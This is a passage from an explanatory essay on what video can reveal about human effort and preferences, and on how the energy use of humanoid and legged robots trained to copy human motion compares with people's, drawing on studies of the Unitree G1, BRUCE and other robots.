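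The earlier test of inverse dynamics showed that random errors much smaller than 5 degrees can make the torques very uncertain. Video errors may do less damage than their size suggests, because part of the error is a steady offset, which doesn't affect the calculated acceleration. Jitter does more damage. If a system filming at 60 frames a second misplaces a point by a random 5 mm in each frame, the calculated acceleration will typically be off by 44 m/s², more than four times the acceleration due to gravity. Smoothing reduces the jitter but also flattens real peaks in the movement.

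Another problem is estimating the force under the feet. *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories* (2026) lists earlier systems that do this from video. One from 2022 had a typical error of 83 newtons, or about 12% of the weight of a 70 kg person. Another, tested on 14 people, had errors of 11 to 13% for the vertical and front-to-back forces and larger errors for the sideways force. Some of the listed systems weren't compared with force plates. Even a perfect estimate of the total force wouldn't always be enough, because a person standing on both feet can shift load from one to the other with almost no visible movement.

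The mass of anything the person carries is also unknown. Leaving out the 20 kg box in the opening example would understate the torque at the lower back by 78 newton-metres. If a system could judge the box's mass to within 4 kg, as the observers did in the ideal conditions, the error would fall to about 16 newton-metres.

Dividing the torque among the muscles adds an error that better cameras can't fix. In the stroke study, the best rule for dividing it differed between the affected and unaffected legs. Muscle properties are also uncertain, and *From Pixels to Newtons* (Lauer, 2026) cites a finding that this uncertainty alone can change the predicted knee force during a squat by up to 2.1 times body weight. The last stage, from muscle activity to energy, relies on models like the one that failed the arm-swinging test.

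### Skipping the physics

Lauer avoided most of these stages by training a neural network on videos of people whose artificial hips and knees contain force sensors. The 2,600 videos show 26 patients doing activities that range from walking to cycling, and each video is paired with the measured force between the bones. Lauer predicted each patient's forces from ordinary single-camera video, using a network trained on the other 25 patients.

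The average error was 0.32 times body weight at the hip and 0.23 at the knee, or 16% and 10% of the peak force. This is about as accurate as laboratory methods that use markers and force plates. The network used positions and velocities but not accelerations, because calculating accelerations amplified the noise and didn't improve the predictions.

These forces include the pull of the muscles, so the sensors detect co-contraction that doesn't show on video. But the network predicts from video alone, so it can at best estimate the amount of co-contraction typical of a given movement. It would predict the same force for two patients who looked identical on film, even if one was much tenser.

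The network seems to rely partly on what is typical. Giving it the name of the activity reduced its error from 16.3% to 13.5% in one comparison, and giving it other features of the video instead reduced the error to 12.9%. Lauer also tested the network on four patients from a different project, using body poses reconstructed from markers. The typical error at the knee more than doubled, from 0.20 to 0.45 times body weight. Part of the increase may come from differences between the implants, but the largest errors, above 0.9, occurred when patients deliberately walked in a crouch or with a bounce. A network like this may be least reliable for the unusual movements that would reveal most about a person's preferences.

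Researchers have also tried to estimate energy directly from video, since the force between bones doesn't measure it. *Deep Learning for Metabolic Rate Estimation from Biosignals* (2025) cites CaloriNet, a 2018 system that estimates calories from a person's silhouette. Such a system could learn that climbing stairs takes more energy than sitting, but a load that didn't change how the silhouette moved would make its estimate wrong.

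### Effort spent and effort minded

Even if a camera could measure exactly how much energy a person used, it wouldn't show how much the person minded using that energy.

Consider two people on a short escalator, one walking up and the other standing still. Suppose walking takes 4,200 joules more than standing and saves 6 seconds. If v is what a second is worth to a person and λ is what a joule costs them, walking is worthwhile when

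6 · v > 4,200 · λ

The walker must therefore value a second at more than 700 joules, and the person standing must value it at less. The perfect camera can measure the 4,200 joules but not v or λ. The walker may hate exertion but be about to miss a train, while the person standing may enjoy exercise but have nowhere to be. An observer could narrow down the ratio v/λ by watching the same person on escalators of different speeds, but would also need to know how hurried the person was to find out how much they dislike effort.

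Sometimes an observer can learn almost nothing about a person's preferences from how much effort they exert. A warehouse worker who lifts 300 boxes in a shift uses a lot of energy, but the job determines most of it. How the worker chooses to lift is more informative, provided the observer knows what the alternatives were and how much effort they would have taken.

Lauer's network can suggest such alternatives. It searched for small changes to each recorded movement that would lower the predicted peak force, and typically found a reduction of 0.12 times body weight from moving the joints an average of 26 mm. For getting up from a chair, it placed the feet further under the knees and kept the trunk more upright. We can't conclude that patients who stood up in their usual way didn't mind the load on their joints. The reduction is a prediction rather than a measurement from the implants, and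 the new movement might take more muscular effort or feel less stable. Like the walkers who were new to the knee braces, the patients may never have tried it.

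## What robots that copy human motion get wrong about effort

Engineers train humanoid robots on hours of recorded human movement, much of it from internet video. The robot has to reach each pose with its own motors, which may take far more or less energy than the demonstrator used.

### From a person's poses to a robot's motors

In *PHUMA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compiled 73 hours of human motion for this purpose and followed the usual procedure. First, a program *retargets* the motion by finding joint angles that bring the robot's body parts as close as possible to the person's, allowing for their different proportions. Their version also keeps the joints within the robot's limits and stops the feet from floating, sinking into the floor or sliding. Then a simulated robot practises following the retargeted motion. It earns reward for staying close to the target poses and loses reward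 for behaviour the engineers want to avoid, such as abrupt commands.

Retargeting uses positions and angles, not torques, so it can copy a pose even when the reason for it is absent. In the earlier example, a person holding a 20 kg box leaned back by 11 cm to stay balanced. A robot copying that person would lean back even with nothing in its hands. Lee and colleagues discard clips in which the centre of mass is far outside the feet. This removes the worst cases, but a smaller lean would pass.

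Retargeting can also make the robot exert effort that the person never did. Lee and colleagues show that an earlier method, GMR, scales down the target poses when the recorded person is short, so the robot crouches even while the person stands upright.

### The engineer sets the price of effort

Lee and colleagues publish the full reward for one of their two training programs, the one they used in simulation. The robot can earn at most 1.2 per step for accuracy, and the penalties are subtracted from that.

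| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the positions of body parts | 0.5 |
| Matching their rotations | 0.3 |
| Matching the height of the pelvis | 0.2 |
| Matching velocities | 0.1 |
| Matching rates of rotation | 0.1 |
| Power: size of force times speed, summed over the joints | −0.00001 |
| Squared change in the action since the last step | −0.2 |

The weight on power plays the same role as λ, the penalty on acting in the first section, and it is small. In simulations by Choi, Kim and Kim (*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, 2026), the joints of the Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about 33 kg, do about 150 joules of absolute work per second at 1 m/s. The penalty for 150 watts is 0.0015 per step, so a gait that used half the power would gain 0.00075 in reward per step. If the robot's body is typically 3 cm from its target, and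 we treat that error as a single distance, it could gain the same reward by moving 0.3 mm closer.

For the policy that ran on a real G1, Lee and colleagues used a different program, BeyondMimic. It penalises changes in the action, joints near their limits and unwanted contacts, but not power or torque. The penalty weight on power therefore fell from 0.00001 to zero, although the human recordings came from the same collection. *UniAct* (2025), another system for the G1, also adapts its tracking from BeyondMimic, so one team's choice of penalties can spread to other projects.

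The penalties are there to keep the motion smooth and the hardware safe, and none of these engineers claims that the penalties measure what people care about. Lee and colleagues judged their robots by how accurately they followed the motion, not by how much energy they used.

Penalizing effort more heavily would have a limited effect if the robot still had to track the poses closely. As the proofs about imitation without actions showed, a body with one motor per joint has essentially one set of torques for each motion, apart from forces that cancel between two points of contact, so the poses the engineer chooses determine most of the effort.

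### How muscles and motors use energy

The poses suited a body with muscles and tendons, which use energy differently from electric motors.

| | Muscles and tendons | Electric motors |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a force without moving | Uses energy | Heats the windings in proportion to torque squared |
| Changing force quickly | Uses extra energy, as the arm-swinging experiment suggested | Has no separate term in the usual formula |
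| Moving a load | Uses energy for the work | Uses energy for the work and for friction |
| Braking | Tendons store some energy and return it | Many robots lose the energy as heat |
| Stiffening a joint | Opposing muscles both have to pull | A software setting is enough until something pushes the joint |

A motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the current squared. Engineers summarise this with a *motor constant* K, so that

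heat per second = (torque / K)²

Suppose a 33 kg robot stands with both knees bent, and its weight acts along a line 10 cm behind the knees. Each leg supports about 160 newtons, so each knee motor has to hold a torque of about 16 newton-metres. If K is 5 N·m/√W at the joint, an illustrative round figure, each motor produces about 11 watts of heat. The knees aren't moving, so the mechanical work is zero. If the robot crouches until the line is 20 cm behind the knees, the heat quadruples to about 43 watts per leg. If it straightens its legs until the line passes through the knees, the knee motors produce no heat.

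Neither penalty in Lee and colleagues' table would discourage this crouch. The power penalty is zero because nothing moves, and the penalty on changes in action is zero because the action stays the same from one step to the next. A penalty on squared torque would discourage it. A person holding the same crouch also uses energy, but in the squat experiment, doubling the torque roughly tripled the extra energy, while a squared-torque penalty would quadruple.

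Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026) measured electrical power on a real robot in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*. They moved the left arm of a standing G1 through about a thousand trajectories and fitted a formula for power with terms for mechanical work, heat in the motor windings and friction. The formula accounted for 93% of the variation in average power among the 897 movements they kept. It accounted for 96.5% among 46 further movements at new speeds, but its typical error rose from 1.1 to 3.6 watts.

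For those 46 movements, heat in the windings made up 42% of the predicted power, friction that grows with speed 38%, and mechanical work only 10%. The share for mechanical work is low partly because the formula treats braking as energy returned, so lifting and lowering the arm largely cancel. But an observer who estimated the arm's electricity use from mechanical work would miss most of it. By the same formula, holding a torque of 5 newton-metres at the elbow, roughly what a 2 kg weight 25 cm away exerts, produces about 10 watts of heat.

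Squared torque is a better proxy for the energy used in holding still, but it doesn't suit every joint. In the fit, friction accounted for all the losses in two of the three wrist joints, and torque for none. A penalty on squared torque would discourage those joints from pushing hard, even though pushing hard used little electricity, and would ignore how fast they turned.

In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026) nevertheless trained the same arm with a penalty on squared torque. They calculated electrical power at every training step but gave it a weight of zero, because squared torque is simpler and smoother to optimise. So even a team that has measured a robot's energy use may have practical reasons to train it to minimise something else.

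### Does copying people save energy?

One simulation seems to show that copying human motion directly wastes a lot of energy. In *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies*, Malhotra, Chong and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 people doing four tasks and mapped their movements onto a simulated humanoid. They calculated the power of the robot's joints and used a musculoskeletal model to calculate the power of the people's muscles. After adjusting for body mass, they concluded that human muscles were 3.3 times as efficient as the robot's actuators.

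However, the two calculations used different formulas. The one for the person summed positive and negative power, so braking cancelled driving, while the one for the robot summed absolute values, so braking added to the total. Suppose a squat absorbs 100 joules on the way down and takes 100 joules on the way up. The human formula gives 0 joules and the robot formula gives 200, even if the two bodies are identical.

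The gap was largest for jumping, walking in place and squatting, in which the body repeatedly rises and falls. The difference in formulas alone would produce that pattern. Both simulations also ignored contact forces, although the ground supports the whole body in these tasks. Neither calculated metabolic energy or electrical power, so the factor of 3.3 is poor evidence about how efficient muscles and motors are.

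Copying people can save a robot energy. Choi and colleagues trained a G1 to walk with and without an *adversarial motion prior*. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded human ones, and the robot earns more reward the harder they are to distinguish. The robot doesn't have to follow any particular recording. With 127 clips of human walking, the simulated cost of transport fell by 11.7% at matched speeds, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across three training runs. But the robot was also less reliable, failing to make progress in 16% of episodes, compared with almost none without the prior.

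On the real G1, the same addition reduced the energy cost of walking forwards from 0.581 to 0.521, or about 10%. Posture may be part of the reason, since the robot walked more upright and with straighter knees with human data than without it. These figures count only joint work, not the heat from holding a knee bent, so the saving in electricity could be larger.

The simulated robot did not distribute effort the way people do. In human walking, the ankles supply 40–50% of the positive work, according to a study that Choi and colleagues cite. In the robot, the motion prior raised the ankles' share of the work done by the ankles, knees and hips from about 5% to only about 11%, while the hips supplied about 70%. Part of this difference arises because the human percentage includes energy returned by tendons, which the robot lacks.

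Copying an animal gave a less favourable result. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, trained one version of a simulated four-legged robot with an adversarial prior based on 4.5 seconds of dog motion, and another with a hand-designed reward and no dog motion. They then gave both versions an added reward for softening impacts. This reward favours poses in which a foot's landing causes a much smaller jolt than it would if all the joints were locked. The table gives the cost of transport on flat ground.

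| Reward | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog motion | 1.63 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Dog motion and impact reward | 1.33 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Hand-designed | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Hand-designed and impact reward | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The impact reward reduced the robot's cost of transport by 18.4% when it copied the dog at 1 m/s, but by only 2.8% at 2 m/s. Wang and colleagues claim improvements of up to 32%, but the largest reduction in cost of transport in their tables is about 20%.

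At every speed, the robot used more energy when it was trained to copy a dog than when it was trained with a hand-designed reward alone, even when only the version that copied the dog had the impact reward. This may be because the robot's body is so unlike a dog's, with propellers mounted at its knees for flying. But the hand-designed reward also included a small penalty on torque, which the other version lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying. The researchers also don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

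### Finding an economical gait for the robot's own body

An engineer who wants an efficient robot can set a limit on energy use instead of choosing a penalty for it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *ECO* (2026) for BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid. For walking at 0.1 m/s, they allowed 60 joules of joint work in 24 seconds, an average of 2.5 watts. During training, an algorithm raises the penalty on energy use when the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it when the robot stays within the limit.

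A limit in joules is easier to interpret than a penalty weight of 0.00001, but the engineer still has to choose it. Huang and colleagues tried limits from 20 to 100 joules and chose 60 as the best compromise between saving energy and walking steadily. They also tried fixed penalty weights, but low weights saved little energy and high weights made the robot fall. A well-chosen fixed weight could favour the same gait as the limit, so the advantage of a limit may be that it makes the gait easier to learn.

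In ten 10-second walks on the real robot at about 0.12 m/s, the budget method averaged 1.7 watts of joint power. Standard reinforcement learning averaged 3.9 watts, and a conventional controller based on a model of the robot averaged 9.1 watts.

BRUCE learned to walk with straighter knees and lighter steps, although the training included no human recordings. The engineers guided its style in other ways, such as requiring left-right symmetry and rewarding a set body height and foot height, but standard reinforcement learning with the same guidance produced a walk with more bent knees. BRUCE did not learn to roll from heel to toe as people do, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this would take more energy with its hardware. A robot that copied human poses would copy both the straight knees, which seem to save energy for people and BRUCE alike, and the heel-to-toe roll, which may save energy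 only for people.

Simple legged machines can walk down a gentle slope without motors, powered by gravity. Early in training, Choi and colleagues therefore tilted gravity by up to 5 degrees, so the simulated G1 was in effect walking downhill. They also penalised positive work and rewarded steady progress. They then removed all this help and let the robot finish learning on level ground.

In simulation, the cost of transport fell by between 6.8% at 0.5 m/s and 15.2% at 2 m/s. At 1 m/s it fell by 9.7%, compared with 5.9% with the extra rewards but no tilted gravity. The tilt had to be temporary, because in a separate test, keeping it throughout training roughly doubled the cost of transport on level ground at 2 m/s.

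On the real G1, the method reduced the cost of walking forwards by 16.3% with the human motion prior and by 4.5% without it. The smaller reduction was within the variation between trials. Walking backwards hardly improved in either case. These hardware results are preliminary, because the researchers tested one trained policy per condition, with two to six walks in each direction.

A third approach gives the robot something like tendons. In *Physical Imitation Learning*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged Unitree Go2 with springs alongside the motors at eight of its joints. Each spring's torque depends only on the joint's angle. An algorithm records the torques the learned controller requires at each angle and shapes the springs to supply as much of the power as possible, leaving the rest to the motors.

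On flat ground, the springs supplied 95% of the positive joint power, leaving 1.1 of 21.7 watts for the motors. On the roughest ground, they supplied only 13%. A walking robot on flat ground needs nearly the same torque every time a joint passes through a given angle, so a spring can supply it. On rough ground, the robot has to keep reacting, so the torque it needs at each angle varies.

The controller had to learn its gait with the springs in place. When Ma and colleagues fitted springs to a gait the robot had learned without them, they saved only 17% on flat ground. This suggests that just adding springs to a robot that copies human walking wouldn't reproduce the savings from human tendons, because the robot's gait and springs have to suit each other.

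### Joint work is not battery power

The studies of whole robots all measure energy as work at the joints, while the study of the G1's arm measured electricity.

| Study | Robot | Where tested | What "energy" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | Humanoid | Simulation | Muscle power for people, absolute joint power for the robot |
| Wang and colleagues | Four-legged robot | Simulation | Joint work |
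| Choi and colleagues | G1 | Simulation and hardware | Absolute joint work |
| Huang and colleagues | BRUCE | Simulation and hardware | Absolute joint work |
| Ma and colleagues | Go2 | Simulation | Positive joint work |
| Deniz and colleagues | G1 arm | Hardware | Measured electrical power |

Battery life depends on the robot's total power draw, not just joint work. At 1 m/s, the 16.3% reduction on the real G1 would save about 28 of the 170 watts of joint work. But the G1 also draws 135 watts while standing at rest, according to Deniz and colleagues, so the saving is closer to 9% of a total of about 305 watts. The true figure also depends on heat in the motors, which the walking study didn't measure and which could have risen or fallen.

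Springs have a similar problem. If a robot stops where a spring pushes harder than the joint needs, the motor has to hold against the spring. Holding still takes no mechanical work but heats the motor's windings, and Ma and colleagues' simulation doesn't include this heat.

### Transferring the cost instead of the poses

A robot could instead learn what people were trying to achieve and find its own way of achieving it. In 2010, Katja Mombaur, Anh Truong and Jean-Paul Laumond used the cost they had fitted to people's walking paths, described earlier, to plan paths for the humanoid robot HRP-2. HRP-2 could compute a natural-looking path to a new target without the recording of a person's walk that a pose-tracking robot would need. *An Optimal Control-Based Formulation to Determine Natural Locomotor Paths for Humanoid Robots* (Mombaur, Laumond and Yoshida, 2010) also used optimal control to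 plan such paths.

This approach transfers preferences about paths but not a penalty on effort, because the model leaves out masses and forces. Its weight on sideways acceleration presumably reflects how human hips and legs work, and sideways steps may be easier or harder for a robot than for a person.

The recovered cost function is also uncertain, since the 2010 and 2021 studies found very different weights. *Generation of human walking paths* reports that simpler cost functions reproduce people's paths significantly better than earlier ones, partly because it describes the path by distance instead of time. Such differences may not matter much if the robot only has to follow a plausible path, but they matter more if the engineer wants to know which movements people find effortful.

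*An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions* (Clever and Mombaur) uses a simplified body model whose parameters can be set to represent either a person or a robot. Researchers can fit a cost to the human version, then use that cost to compute a new movement for the robot version. However, the model's legs lengthen and shorten like springs instead of bending at the knee, so it can't represent the torque needed to hold a bent knee. Supplying that torque is one of the main ways copying a pose can waste electricity.

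Ideally, an engineer would keep the part of the cost that describes the task and replace the human cost of effort with the robot's electrical power. They would then have to decide how to weigh that power against time. Suppose we infer from a person's reaches that saving a second is worth 20 joules of metabolic energy to them. Deniz and colleagues estimated that the real G1's arm used an average of 71.5 joules per reach over 30 reaches, on top of what the robot draws at rest. The robot uses nearly twice that, 135 joules, for each second it stands. So if it has more work to do afterwards, it should usually hurry much more than a value of 20 joules per second would suggest.

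How much a person dislikes effort may not be relevant when a robot works alone. Someone who asks a robot to fetch a box doesn't have to lift it, so their dislike of lifting shouldn't determine how the robot does it. But if the person and the robot carry a table together, the robot has to choose how much of the weight to leave to the person. That choice should depend on how much the person minds effort, which copying the person's poses wouldn't reveal.

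### When looking human is the goal

Many people want robots to move like humans, whether or not it saves energy. Lee and colleagues point out that robots trained only to reach a commanded speed often walk effectively but don't look human. Malhotra and colleagues designed their system partly for choreographing dances, and a choreographer wouldn't want the robot to replace a deep crouch with a stance that uses less energy. People may also find a robot easier to predict if it moves in familiar ways. Tracking human poses is a sensible objective for these purposes, and it may be worth the extra electricity.

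Even then, the engineer can try to save energy, because many patterns of effort look human enough. Choi and colleagues compared two versions of the real G1, both trained with the human motion prior and one also with tilted gravity. Their strides were hard to tell apart in photographs, but one version used 16.3% less joint work to walk the same distance.
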